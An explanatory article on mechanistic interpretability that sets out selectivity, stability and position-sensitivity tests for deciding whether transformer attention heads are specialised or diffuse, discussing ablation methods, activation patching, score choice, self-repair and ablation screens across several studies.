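# Selectivity, stability and position sensitivity: how to test whether an attention head is specialised or diffuse

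## What does it mean to call an attention head specialised or diffuse?

An attention head is one of the many small units that move information from one part of a text to another inside a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's large language models. GPT-2 small has 144 of them, and current models have far more. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study how trained models compute their answers, often find that one head matters a great deal for one kind of task, and they call such a head specialised. A diffuse head also matters, but its influence is spread over largely unrelated tasks, wordings or places in the prompt.

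If an attention head does only one job, a researcher who knows that job can predict what removing the head will break and what it won't affect. That prediction fails if the head also does other jobs. Three tests help distinguish these cases, and all three require some knowledge of what the head does.

### How a head works

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The splits can look odd. For example, the model Claude Haiku 3.5 receives the year 1776 as two tokens, 1 and 776, according to *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool built at the AI company Anthropic for inspecting attention heads. A language model uses the tokens so far to compute a score (a logit) for every token that could come next, then turns these scores into probabilities.

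For each token, the model keeps a running vector, a long list of numbers that starts out as a representation of the token itself. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token representation and everything earlier layers have added. The model predicts the next token from the vector at the last token.

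At every token, a head settles where to read and what to write. To settle where to read, it computes a query from the current token's vector and a key from the vector of each token up to that point. A query that matches a key well gives a high number, and a function named softmax turns these numbers into attention weights that sum to one. To settle what to write, the head computes a value from each token's vector, averages the values using the attention weights, and adds the transformed average to the current token's stream. In symbols, leaving out a scaling constant:

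Aᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ( (W_Q xᵢ) · (W_K xⱼ) )

h(x)ᵢ = W_O · Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · (W_V xⱼ)

Here xⱼ is the running vector at token j, Aᵢⱼ is the share of its attention that the head at token i gives to token j, and h(x)ᵢ is what the head adds at token i. The four W's are matrices that are learned in training and stay the same for every text. Elhage and colleagues call the reading half the QK circuit, after queries and keys, and the writing half the OV circuit, after outputs and values. We can study the two circuits separately because, once the attention shares are fixed, what the head copies from a token depends only on that token.

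A head is narrow, often working in 64 or 128 dimensions, which is between a tenth and a hundredth of the width of the residual stream. It makes sense to speak of the effect of a single head because the heads in a layer run in parallel and their outputs are added together, so a researcher can remove one term from the sum without changing the layer's other terms. However, the later layers then receive an altered stream, and their outputs may change as a result.

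### The induction head

The induction head is the best-known example of a head with a clear function. When a sequence contains A followed by B, and A appears again, an induction head raises the probability of B. For example, after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it makes "sat" more likely.

Induction takes two heads in different layers. A head in an earlier layer attends to the previous token and writes information about it into the current token's vector, so the vector at the first "sat" records that "cat" came just before. At the second "cat", the induction head computes a query that matches keys containing this information. It therefore attends to the first "sat" and raises the logit of "sat". Because it needs the earlier head, an induction head cannot form in a model with only one layer of attention.

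*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by two properties, tested on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token, and its output raises the logit of the token it attends to. The tokens are random so that the model's knowledge of English doesn't help it predict the next one.

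Even this case is not clear-cut. In Claude Haiku 3.5, Luger and colleagues found heads in the middle layers that match similar tokens rather than identical ones. In a poem, one of these heads attends from "gleam" back to the line break after "dream", matching the two words by their vowel sound. The part of the head that writes output still copies what the head attends to, as it does in heads that match identical tokens. Someone who defined the task as "repeat an earlier sequence" would describe this head differently from someone who defined it as "continue a pattern".

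### Early labels

The practice of sorting heads by role took shape in machine translation research. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) studied models translating English into Russian, German and French. They focused on the encoder, the half of the model that reads the source sentence, which had eight heads in each of six layers. They estimated how much each head contributed to the output, then examined where the important ones attended. They called a head positional if its largest attention weight fell on the same relative position at least 90% of the time, in practice the word just before or just after. A syntactic head picked out words in a given grammatical relation, such as a verb and its object, at least 10% more accurately than a rule that always guesses the most common distance. In the first layer of every model, they also found one head that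 pointed to the rarest words in the sentence.

They then asked what the remaining heads were for. They attached a gate to each head, added a penalty for open gates and went on training, which pushed the model to shut the heads it could do without. On one English–Russian dataset the encoder lost 38 of its 48 heads at a cost of 0.15 points of BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations on which the full model scored 29.6. On film subtitles, four heads were enough to stay within 0.25 points. Heads with clear positional and syntactic roles were the last to go, and every role was still present when 17 heads remained. (A later review, Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, reports that positional heads were among the least important in this work. The original paper has it the other way round.)

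This is an early result on small translation models, and it does not carry over directly to a chatbot, because encoder heads see the whole sentence at once and do not predict a next word. Voita and colleagues also labelled heads by where their attention fell but measured importance by overall translation quality, so they did not check whether the verb–object head mattered only for sentences with objects. The heads' roles also changed as pruning went on, with positional heads beginning to track grammar as well.

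Researchers have since named many more types of head. The survey *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists about forty, from "successor heads" to "truthfulness heads". The share of heads that count as specialised depends heavily on the measure used. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, estimates that 17–19% of heads do identifiable specialised work across a range of smaller models. A related measure, the share of heads that attend to the induction target more than a random baseline would, was about 18% in two of those models but ranged from 4.7% to 27.3% in three models with about a billion active parameters. Xu also uses "selectivity" for the ratio of the attention a head gives to the expected token to the attention that token would get from an even spread. This ratio measures where the head attends, but not whether removing the head would change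 the model's answer.

### Four terms and three tests

A claim that an attention head is specialised should rest on the head's effects, and stating such a claim requires four terms. A *task family* is a group of prompts that ask for the same kind of computation, such as clock-time arithmetic. A *paraphrase* rewords a prompt without changing the task. For example, "What is 3:40 plus 35 minutes?" can become "It is 3:40 now. What time will it be in 35 minutes?" The *decision token* is the position from which the model predicts the first token that settles the answer, usually the last token of the prompt. The *head effect*, written E, is the model's score for the correct answer with the head in place, minus its score after a researcher removes or replaces the head's output. A positive E means the head was helping.

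The tests are then as follows:

- **Selectivity:** the researcher compares E in the family under study with E in other families, the controls.
- **Stability:** the researcher measures how much E changes across paraphrases of the same prompts.
- **Position sensitivity:** the researcher measures how much of E comes from the head's output at the decision token.

A specialised head has a material effect, passes the tests for selectivity and stability, and acts at identifiable tokens. On a strict reading, those tokens must include the decision token. A diffuse head also has a material effect, but it spreads over unrelated families, wordings or positions.

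An ideal induction head would pass all three tests on repeated random sequences. Removing it would hurt performance on those sequences but have little effect on, say, answers to factual questions. Swapping one set of random tokens for another would change nothing, and the head would contribute at the second A, the decision token. Its partner in the earlier layer does its useful writing at the first B, well back in the prompt, so it could satisfy the loose reading of position sensitivity but fail the strict one. The partner also shows that position sensitivity differs from Voita and colleagues' "positional" label, because it attends to a fixed relative position, one token back, but has its effect far from the decision token.

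How selective a head looks depends as much on the choice of controls as on the arithmetic. Olsson and colleagues found that heads meeting their narrow definition also seem to take part in more abstract kinds of learning from the prompt. Such a head would look highly selective if the controls were factual questions, but it might not if they were tasks that the model picks up from a few worked examples.

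The three tests come from separate lines of research. Their combination is not an established standard, and no published work appears to set them out together. The selectivity test comes from ablation screens, in which researchers delete heads one at a time and see which tasks suffer. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, ran one on three models of 7–8 billion parameters, using arithmetic, comparison, digit, date and clock-time task families, with factual questions as a further control. The same study contains a version of the position test, which restores a deleted head's output at only the prompt tokens or only the answer tokens to see which repairs the damage. Concern about stability grew out of statistical work by Méloux and colleagues in 2025, who found that effects measured on single inputs vary greatly. Quirke adds that even the field's more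 common mix of methods, which reads information out of activations and then deletes or swaps them, has no agreed validation protocol.

### Three things "diffuse" can mean

Researchers use the word, or near relatives of it, for three properties that need not go together.

A head has broad attention when it spreads its attention weights thinly over many tokens. *Counting on Thinking* (2026) measures this with normalised attention entropy, which runs from 0, when all the attention falls on one token, to 1, when every token gets an equal share. Entropy has no fixed relation to a head's importance. In the translation models, sharp focus on one token was mostly associated with importance, but the rare-words head was the most important in its layer despite a low average peak weight. A head could also have broad attention and still be highly selective, if it attended evenly to the whole question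 in every question of one family and in no others.

A head may be diffuse in the sense that it serves several unrelated tasks. This is the meaning that matters here, and it seems to be common. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found only 14 heads in GPT-2 small that might do only one task, which suggests that about 90% of its heads do at least two. The estimate is rough because it relies on people sorting each head's features into related and unrelated groups. Work on much newer models points the same way. *CASS* (2026), a paper on merging models, ranks heads by their contribution to a task relative to their average across tasks, because ranking by raw contribution tends to pick heads that are active across all tasks. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) finds heads with specific functions,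 as work from 2019 did, and some of these heads serve more than one relation between words.

**A single task can be spread across many heads.** *The Dual-Stream Transformer* (2026) compares designs on coreference, which means working out whom a pronoun refers to. In a variant that keeps its heads more independent, one head attended most strongly to the right word in 48.3% of cases. In the ordinary design the heads scored 25–30%, with no clear specialist. These figures measure attention, not how much any head contributed to an answer, but they illustrate the pattern. In *Progress on Attention*, a set of preliminary notes from Anthropic, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues explore a stronger version that they call attention superposition, the idea that a model may fit in more attention behaviours than it has heads, with each behaviour spread over several heads.

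Many-task heads are harder to find when a task is distributed across heads, because all three tests start from E, and E for one head can badly understate that head's role. Suppose that two heads copy the same answer and either is enough. The log-probability of the right answer is −0.1 with one or both heads in place and −3.0 with neither. Removing either head alone gives E = 0, so each appears to contribute nothing, but removing both lowers the log-probability by 2.9. Kadem and Zheng note that, in head removal generally, importance belongs partly to the combination when components overlap or compensate for each other.

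It is an open question how often a task is distributed across several heads. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) assumes that very few heads matter for any one task, and uses that assumption to find them with fewer measurements. Quirke's results contain both patterns. In the Qwen model, one head dominated arithmetic, while in Llama the digit tasks depended on a group of five. A head in such a group can still be perfectly specialised, with a modest effect on one task family and none on any other. When a task is distributed, researchers need to remove heads in groups as well as singly before they classify any of them as specialised or diffuse.

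### Inactive heads

A head with no effect in any family is inactive rather than diffuse, although the two can look alike on a chart because neither shows a peak. A score computed as a ratio makes the confusion worse, since effects of 0.002 in one family and 0.001 in another give a ratio of two even though both may be noise. A test therefore has to check the size of E first.

Attention weights are a poor guide to whether a head is inactive. A head's output is a weighted average of value vectors, so a head can attend sharply to a token and still add almost nothing if that token's value vector is close to zero. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, compared twelve ways of spotting inactive heads in 14 models by switching off the heads that each method flagged and checking accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.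 On average, they could switch off more than 12% of heads and stay within one percentage point of the original accuracy. The size of a head's output was the best signal in most models. The older method, which looks for heads that attend mostly to the first token, missed inactive heads amounting to more than 7% of all heads. They did not treat very even attention as a sign of inactivity, because heads in early layers often have it and early layers tend to matter.

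Sandoval-Segura and colleagues chose the 12% separately for each input, so it is not a fixed set of dead heads. They cite earlier work on Llama 2 in which removing a particular head made no difference on Wikipedia text but did on code from GitHub. A head can therefore be called inactive only relative to the prompts it has been tested on. For example, when nothing in a passage repeats, the induction head normally attends to the first token and adds almost nothing, so a researcher who tested it only on such passages would wrongly conclude that it was inactive in general.

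## How is a head's effect measured?

The head effect E depends on the head, the task family, the wording of the prompts and the token at which a researcher removes the head's output. Written out in full:

E(h, f, p, t) = average over x of [ S(x) − S(x with the output of h at t replaced) ]

Here x runs over the prompts of family f in wording p, and S is the model's score for the correct answer. Prompts differ in length, so t is a role in the prompt, such as "the last token", rather than a fixed position number. Without t, the replacement covers every token. Averaging over prompts reduces the noise.

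The selectivity test varies f, the stability test varies p and the position sensitivity test varies t, each holding the other arguments fixed. The formula does not specify what replaces the head's output, which run of the model receives the replacement, or which score S to use. Each of these choices can change E enough to change whether a head is judged specialised or diffuse.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

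Zero ablation sets the head's output to zero. Mean ablation sets it to the head's average output over a set of prompts, and resample ablation sets it to the head's output on another prompt.

Suppose that on one prompt a head adds 1.2 to the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one. Its average contribution to that preference over many prompts is 0.9, and on a second prompt, where the other answer is correct, its contribution is −0.8. If later layers passed everything on unchanged, zero ablation would give E = 1.2, mean ablation 0.3, and resample ablation from the second prompt 2.0.

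These figures measure different things. Most of this head's output is the same on every prompt, and zero ablation counts that constant part as an effect. Later layers always received it during training, so removing it may also put the model in a state it never normally enters. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a guide based on their own practice, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) call mean ablation slightly more principled than zero ablation, since zero has no special meaning for an activation. Resample ablation gives the largest figure here because it adds evidence for the wrong answer as well as removing evidence for the right one.

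Mean ablation can also mislead, depending on which prompts are averaged over. For example, a head's only job might be to signal that the prompt is a clock-time question. Its output would barely change across clock-time prompts, so replacing it with its average over those prompts would do almost nothing, and E would be near zero. Replacing it with an average over general text would remove the signal, and E could be large.

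Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place all three ablations on one scale. They study a number inside the model that differs between a true statement and its false twin. Call its value a on the true statement and a′ on the false one, with midpoint m and difference Δ = a′ − a. Setting the number to any value v then amounts to a dose:

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

A dose λ of 1 leaves the value unchanged, 0 moves it to the midpoint, and −1 replaces it with the value from the false statement. If the true statement's value a is 3 and the false statement's value a′ is 1, zero ablation gives λ = −2, a change 1.5 times as large as the full swap. If a is 2.2 and a′ is 1.8, zero ablation gives λ = −10, a change 5.5 times as large as the swap. Replacing a with a dataset mean of 2.2 would leave the true statement in that second pair unchanged. An average E can therefore mix prompts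 on which the researcher changed nothing with prompts on which the change was very large. Ahmad and colleagues worked mostly with single neurons, whereas a whole head's output is a vector, so the formula does not carry over exactly, but the problem of uneven doses still applies.

### Activation patching in two directions

Activation patching gives a researcher more control over what the replacement changes. *PatchLens* (2026) describes the basic experiment using the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model completes with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome". The researcher runs the model on the first prompt and saves its activations, runs it on the second, then runs it on the second again with one activation copied from the first run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", the copied activation carries enough of the difference between the prompts to shift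 the answer.

Researchers usually call the prompt they care about clean and its partner corrupted, and they can copy in either direction. Copying from corrupted into clean, also known as noising, asks whether the head's normal output was necessary for the answer. This is resample ablation with a carefully chosen partner, and it fits the definition of E directly. Copying from clean into corrupted, or denoising, asks whether the head's output is sufficient to bring the answer back. Its result is usually a share of the lost score:

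R = (S_patched − S_corrupted) / (S_clean − S_corrupted)

An R of 1 means full recovery, and 0 means none.

Noising and denoising can pick out different components. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a toy model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the score of "Prize" when both words are present there. The corrupted prompts are random words. Noising either the head or the neuron breaks the answer, so both look necessary. Denoising the head alone does not restore the answer, because "Peace" is still missing, but denoising the neuron restores it fully. If two heads are redundant, noising one has no effect, but denoising either one restores the answer. Using only noising will therefore miss redundant heads, and using only denoising will miss heads that depend on another component.

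The corrupted prompt also determines which of a head's functions the experiment can detect. Swapping "Angela Merkel is the leader of" for "Joe Biden is the leader of" reveals components that distinguish the two politicians, but not components that register that the answer should be a country, because both prompts need a country. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching over plain ablation in most situations, partly because of this precision and partly because patching tends to keep the model closer to its normal states. The precision is a drawback when testing for specialisation, because a narrow pair of prompts can hide the general work that would make a head diffuse.

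Zhang and Nanda's *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) measured how much such choices matter. One test case was indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small. Given "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", the model should answer "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues had already mapped the heads involved, including three "name movers" that copy the right name to the output, so Zhang and Nanda could compare their results against a known answer. They patched each head's output from the clean run into the corrupted run, across 500 prompts, and counted a head as detected if its effect lay two standard deviations from the average.

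When Zhang and Nanda corrupted only the second "John", they found at most one of the three name movers. When they changed the first "John" and "Mary" instead, almost every variant of the method found all three. Replacing a name with another name also produced a different list of important heads than adding random noise to the name's representation. On clean prompts the name movers gave 0.58 of their attention to the right name, but under noise they split it between the two names, 0.26 and 0.21. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping in similar words wherever possible. They tested models of up to 6 billion parameters and only patched clean activations into corrupted runs.

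Even with a sound corruption, E for the same head on the same task can differ several-fold between prompts. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, gave models worked examples of a three-word pattern, such as A-B-B, and had them complete another. In Gemma 2-2B, the patching score of one leading head rose from 0.9 with one example to 7.4 with ten, though largely the same heads ranked highest throughout. If the cutoff for a "material effect" were 2, that head would count as inactive with one example and important with ten.

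Wessel also denoised a group of heads together. With no examples in the prompt, the model followed the A-B-A rule 1% of the time. Copying in the outputs of 16 of its 208 heads from a ten-example prompt raised this to 56%, while copying in the outputs of random heads outside the circuit gave less than 1%.

### Which score to use

The score S can be the log-probability of the correct answer, the logit difference (the correct answer's logit minus that of a chosen wrong answer), or accuracy, which is 1 if the model ranks the correct answer first and 0 otherwise. Suppose only four words can follow "John gave a book to", and the model gives logits of 5 to "Mary" and 3 each to "John", "the" and "a". The table shows invented results of removing each of three heads.

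| Head removed | Logits after removal (Mary, John, the, a) | E in log-probability | E in logit difference (Mary − John) | E in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: favours Mary over John | 4.4, 3.9, 3, 3 | 0.40 | 1.5 | 0 |
| B: favours any name | 3.2, 1.2, 3, 3 | 0.68 | 0 | 0 |
| C: holds down "the" | 5, 3, 5.1, 3 | 0.52 | 0 | 1 |

Each head ranks first on a different score. Removing head B lowers the log-probability most, because the non-names then take a large share of the probability. Only head A affects the logit difference, because it alone separates the two names. Removing head C hurts accuracy most, because "the" then beats "Mary" by 0.1.

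The logit difference is the most useful measure for IOI, because the task is to choose between the names, and heads B and C would help with many other sentences too. Both guides recommend it. Apart from a rescaling step, the logit difference is a sum of contributions from the components that write to the residual stream, so a head that contributes 1 counts for 1 whatever the others contribute. Probability doesn't add up this way. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Log-probability changes little once the correct answer is much more likely than the alternatives, so it can understate the effect of heads that raise the logit of an answer the model already gets right.

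Measuring effects by probability can also miss heads that push against the correct answer. Wang and colleagues found two such heads, which they called "negative name movers". When Zhang and Nanda swapped names, the corrupted model gave the correct name a probability of only 0.03 on average, so no head could lower it by more than that. One of the negative heads scored −0.022, short of the detection threshold of −0.027. With another corruption, which reduced the probability to 0.0005, the probability metric detected neither head, but logit difference still detected them.

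The choice of score affects where in the prompt an effect seems to fall. On factual questions, Zhang and Nanda restored the output of MLP layers, the blocks of neurons between attention layers, at different tokens of the subject's name. When they corrupted the prompt by swapping words, the effect at the name's last token was 4.33 times the effect at its middle tokens measured by probability, but only 1.22 times measured by logit difference. A test of position sensitivity would therefore show sharp concentration with probability and almost none with logit difference.

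Logit difference can also make a patch that breaks the model look like a partial recovery. If the clean prompt has a difference of +3 and the corrupted prompt −3, a patch that made all the logits equal would produce a difference of 0, an apparent recovery of 50%. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the individual logits as well and computing several scores, which takes little extra compute once the model has run. Comparing families is harder still, because an arithmetic question has no obvious counterpart to "John", so the size of E will depend on which wrong answer the researcher picks.

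### When other heads make up the loss

E includes any adjustment that later layers make after a head is removed, and these adjustments often counteract the removal. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed one attention layer from a language model and saw another layer compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off parts of a network at random and so might be expected to encourage backups. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, the compensation was roughly 70% of the original contribution.

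Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same self-repair when they removed individual heads from models of several families and sizes, using the full range of training text rather than a narrow task. The repair was incomplete on average and varied widely between prompts, sometimes overshooting the original effect. They traced part of it to LayerNorm, which rescales the final vector before the model computes logits, so removing one contribution can make the others count for more. Another part came from small groups of neurons that normally counteract the head's output and stop doing so when the head is removed.

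Negative heads can behave the same way. *Copy Suppression* (2023) removes the three name movers in IOI and measures the change in each later head's direct contribution to the logit difference, as a share of the total change. The two negative name movers account for 39% of the repair. They normally lower the correct name's logit, and they lower it less when the signal for that name is weaker.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows how far ablation can mislead. Removing all three name movers, the heads most directly responsible for the answer in IOI, lowers the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29. This small drop understates their importance, because eight known backup heads roughly triple their combined contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68, when the name movers are removed. Removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of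 their individual effects.

The backups are hard to find in the intact model because a head that does nothing until another fails looks the same as one that never does anything. Gong and colleagues therefore measure each head's effect with and without the name movers, and rank heads by the increase when the name movers are removed. This ranking places a known backup above a randomly chosen other head about 94% of the time, compared with about 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. As a control, they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, and the figure fell to 40%, so the backups emerge in response to losing the name movers in particular.

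The method needs a researcher to supply the first set of heads, and the evidence for it is weaker outside this one well-mapped circuit. The ranking agreed with direct measurements of repair in eleven of twelve other tests, but the average correlation across the twelve was only 0.12.

Researchers still disagree about how repair works. Rushing and Nanda concluded that it has several causes. Ahmad and colleagues argue that it has one, a fixed opposition to the head's effect that exists even when nothing has been removed. Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the logit difference and a later component subtracts 0.6 for every 1.0 the head adds, leaving a net gain of 0.8. Removing the head also removes the opposition, so E is 0.8. The later component then appears to have contributed 1.2 towards repair, though it has only stopped subtracting.

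Ahmad and colleagues tested this by varying the dose in steps and checking whether the later component's contribution changed linearly, as it would if the opposition were fixed. If a component switched on only after damage, its contribution would stay flat and then rise. In four models of 7–9 billion parameters, 68 of the 81 components they tested had a reliable slope, and 52 of those opposed the signal. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the results at doses in between. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads in the IOI circuit that their intervention could reach fitted the pattern. The four larger models were tested on only one task, judging statements true or false, and only on components whose weights were already related to truth or falsity. The results therefore don't show how much of the repair on ordinary text has this explanation.

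The two accounts have the same consequence for testing specialisation. E correctly measures what the model would lose without the head, but it can be a poor measure of what the head does. Suppose a head adds 2.0 in both a clock-time family and a digit family, and a backup restores 70% of the loss in the clock-time family only. E is then 0.6 for clock times and 2.0 for digits, so the head looks like a digit specialist although it does the same work in both. Removing the head together with its backup would correct this, but there are far too many possible groups of heads to try them all, so researchers search for useful groups or estimate effects from random masks, which switch off many heads at a time.

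### Learned gates

*Causal Head Gating*, by Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), trains a gate for each head, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the head's output. The model's weights stay frozen while training adjusts all the gates at once to make the correct text as probable as possible. Heads that help should end up with gates near 1, and heads that hurt with gates near 0. The gate of a head that makes no difference could end up anywhere, so Nam and colleagues fit the gates twice more from the same starting point, once with mild pressure towards 1 and once towards 0.

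A facilitating head's gate stays open even under pressure to close, and an interfering head's gate stays shut even under pressure to open. An irrelevant head's gate follows the pressure in either direction. These three cases correspond to positive, negative and zero E, except that the gates of all the other heads are adjusted at the same time.

They fitted gates for four Llama 3 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics, syntax and commonsense questions, ten times for each combination. To check the labels, they switched heads off in order of their scores. The log-probability of the correct text fell as they removed facilitating heads, stayed flat for irrelevant heads and rose for interfering ones. They ran this check with the fitted gates still in place, so it confirms the labels only in the setting that produced them. For a more independent check, they used activation patching on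 word-pair tasks, such as giving antonyms, and on abstract pattern rules. The heads that patching identified had significantly higher facilitation scores than the rest, although each head's score here was its highest over 10 or 20 fits.

The share of heads in each role depended on the task. About 63% of heads were irrelevant for syntax and 65% for commonsense, with roughly a quarter facilitating in each case. For mathematics, 53% were facilitating. The labels also changed a lot from one fit to the next, which is the most important result for anyone labelling heads. The table gives the share of heads that scored at least 0.5 for facilitation, as a range over the four models.

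| Task | Facilitating in all ten fits | Facilitating in at least one fit |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.7–1.5% | 68–73% |
| Commonsense | 3.0–18.7% | 57–75% |
| Mathematics | 18.3–38.3% | 74–81% |

In most fits for syntax, then, the optimiser found a different set of heads that could perform the task. Nam and colleagues conclude that a model contains many overlapping sets of heads, each sufficient, and that a head's role depends on which others are active. On that view, "facilitating for syntax" describes a head in combination with the other active heads, and a single fit is poor evidence of specialisation. The method's labels are best supported for mathematics, where far more heads are facilitating in every fit.

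A contrastive version trains one set of gates to keep one task working while breaking another. Nam and colleagues used it to distinguish between learning a task from examples and following a written instruction for it. When the task was turning singular nouns into plurals, one set of gates cut accuracy with instructions from 98% to 0% and left accuracy with examples at 92%. Gates trained for the opposite effect separated the two poorly. They cut accuracy with examples to 0%, but also cut accuracy with instructions from 98% to 21%. The method can identify which heads matter, but not what they compute.

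### Minimal sufficient sets

In *K-MSHC*, Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty (2025) search instead for the smallest set of heads with built-in redundancy, meaning that after the whole set is removed, restoring any K of its heads brings performance above a threshold. The threshold is a fraction ε of the way from a stripped-down model's performance to the full model's. Their algorithm first finds the layers whose removal lowers performance most. It then draws random groups of heads from those layers and discards the group that restores the least performance if that group falls below the threshold. Once every sampled group passes, it moves on to smaller groups.

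Chowdhary and colleagues ran the search 20 times on Gemma-9B for each of three task families, with K = 10 and ε = 0.25. The tasks were to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, correct sums from incorrect ones, and correct short word problems from incorrect ones. For grammar and for sums, certain heads, which they call "super-heads", turned up in almost every run. For word problems, the pattern was more diffuse and no head dominated. They attribute this to word problems drawing on both language and arithmetic.

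The super-heads for different tasks hardly overlapped, even for sums and word problems. Overlap was greater when weaker heads were included, with grammar and sums sharing about 20% of the heads selected in at least half the runs. The heads for sums were the most widely scattered across layers, which shows that a task can rely on particular heads even when they are spread through the whole depth of a model.

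The contrast between tasks may be partly due to the measurement. S is the accuracy of a simple classifier, not a logit or the model's answer. The researchers trained the classifier to read the model's final internal state, compressed to at most five numbers. A head can therefore count as important for keeping information available that the model never uses in its answer. The classifier scored 0.99 on sums with the full model and 0.55 with the critical layers removed, so with ε at 0.25 a group of ten heads passes if it reaches 0.66. For word problems the scores were 0.77 and 0.56, and the threshold was only 0.61. The smaller gap between scores gives chance more influence over which heads survive each run, and that alone could make a pattern look diffuse. Chowdhary and colleagues also report that the selected heads varied between runs, and they tested only one model with one group of settings.

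## How is selectivity tested?

The simplest ways to compare E in the target family with E in the control families are a difference and a quotient:

margin(h) = E(h, target) − max_c E(h, c)

ratio(h) = E(h, target) / max_c E(h, c)

Here c runs over the control families, so both formulas use only the control most damaged by removing the head. This is a strict standard, and it makes the score depend on the number of controls. Suppose a head has no real effect in any control, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The largest of five measurements averages about 0.023 and the largest of twenty about 0.037, so adding controls that the head doesn't affect lowers the margin. Averaging over the controls removes this bias, but it can hide severe damage to one family when several others are unharmed.

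### An ablation screen over six families

Quirke used the margin to search for selective heads in the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. The table describes the five computation families and the factual control, each with 25 prompts.

| Family | What the prompts ask for |
|---|---|
| Maths | The result of adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing two numbers |
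| Compare | The largest, smallest, middle, closest or farthest of several numbers |
| Digits | Whether a number is odd or even, prime or composite |
| Dates | Which of two dates comes before or after the other |
| Times | The clock time some hours before or after a given time |
| Facts | A fact such as a country's capital |

Quirke set a head's output to zero at every token and recorded how far the log-probability of the correct answer fell in each family. Quirke then grouped up to five heads with the largest margins and measured the damage from removing the whole group. Using each family, including facts, as the target gave 18 combinations of model and family. Quirke judged the group of five cleanly selective in 13 of them. Two other groups damaged their target but also did wider harm, and three failed.

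The table shows five of the 18 combinations. Quirke reports the margins, and the ratios follow from the same figures.

| Model and target family | Damage to target | Largest damage to a control | Margin | Ratio | Quirke's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, maths | 0.166 | 0.005 | 0.161 | 33 | clean |
| Llama, dates | 1.206 | 0.721 | 0.485 | 1.7 | clean |
| Llama, facts | 0.271 | −0.007 | 0.278 | negative | clean |
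| Mistral, digits | 0.543 | 0.240 | 0.303 | 2.3 | broad |
| Mistral, maths | 0.951 | 0.953 | −0.002 | 1.0 | not selective |

The two Llama rows for maths and dates show how far the margin and the ratio can disagree. Removing the five maths heads reduces the probability of the correct answer to about 85% of its original value and barely affects any other family. Removing the five date heads reduces the probability of the correct date to about 30% of its original value, but it also reduces the probability of the correct answer in the worst-hit control to about 49%. The date heads score three times as high as the maths heads on the margin, but the maths heads score twenty times as high on the ratio.

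The ratio suits a claim of specialisation better than the margin does, because a reader told that five heads specialise in dates would not expect removing them to halve the probability of correct answers in another family. The margin is better for finding the heads whose removal most harms performance on a family. However, a high ratio can accompany a very small effect. Removing the most damaging of Llama's five maths heads on its own lowers the log-probability by only 0.042, which reduces the probability by about 4%.

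The ratio is also unstable when the control effect is near zero. If the largest control damage for Llama's maths heads had been 0.010 instead of 0.005, the ratio would have halved, while the margin would have moved only from 0.161 to 0.156. For Llama's fact heads, the largest control damage was slightly negative, meaning that the model did slightly better on every other family without them. This gives a meaningless ratio of −39, although these heads are highly selective. One remedy is to set a minimum for the denominator, such as the typical measurement error. With a minimum of 0.02, the ratio would be about 8 for the maths heads and about 14 for the fact heads.

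Quirke's labels do not follow a cut-off on either the margin or the ratio. Mistral's digit heads count as broad with a margin of 0.303, but Llama's maths heads count as clean with 0.161. Mistral's digit heads also have a higher ratio than Llama's date heads, which count as clean. The figure of 13 out of 18 therefore rests partly on judgement. If the target had to be harmed at least twice as much as the worst-affected control, 12 of the 18 groups would pass. If it had to be harmed at least five times as much, 10 would pass.

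A screen based on margins can also select a head whose removal causes broad damage. Mistral's maths group has five heads, and removing just one of them, in the model's first layer, lowers the log-probability of correct answers to maths questions by 0.877. That head's margin is only 0.001, so removing it must damage some other family by 0.876. It was selected because no head in Mistral had a large margin for maths, and it accounts for most of the group's poor result.

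Quirke checked the screen by removing every possible subset of each group of five heads. Some groups depended on one head and others on all five. Quirke also removed random sets of heads and found that the selected groups were unusual in the combinations Quirke examined, although in several Llama and Mistral cases the damage from random sets also varied widely.

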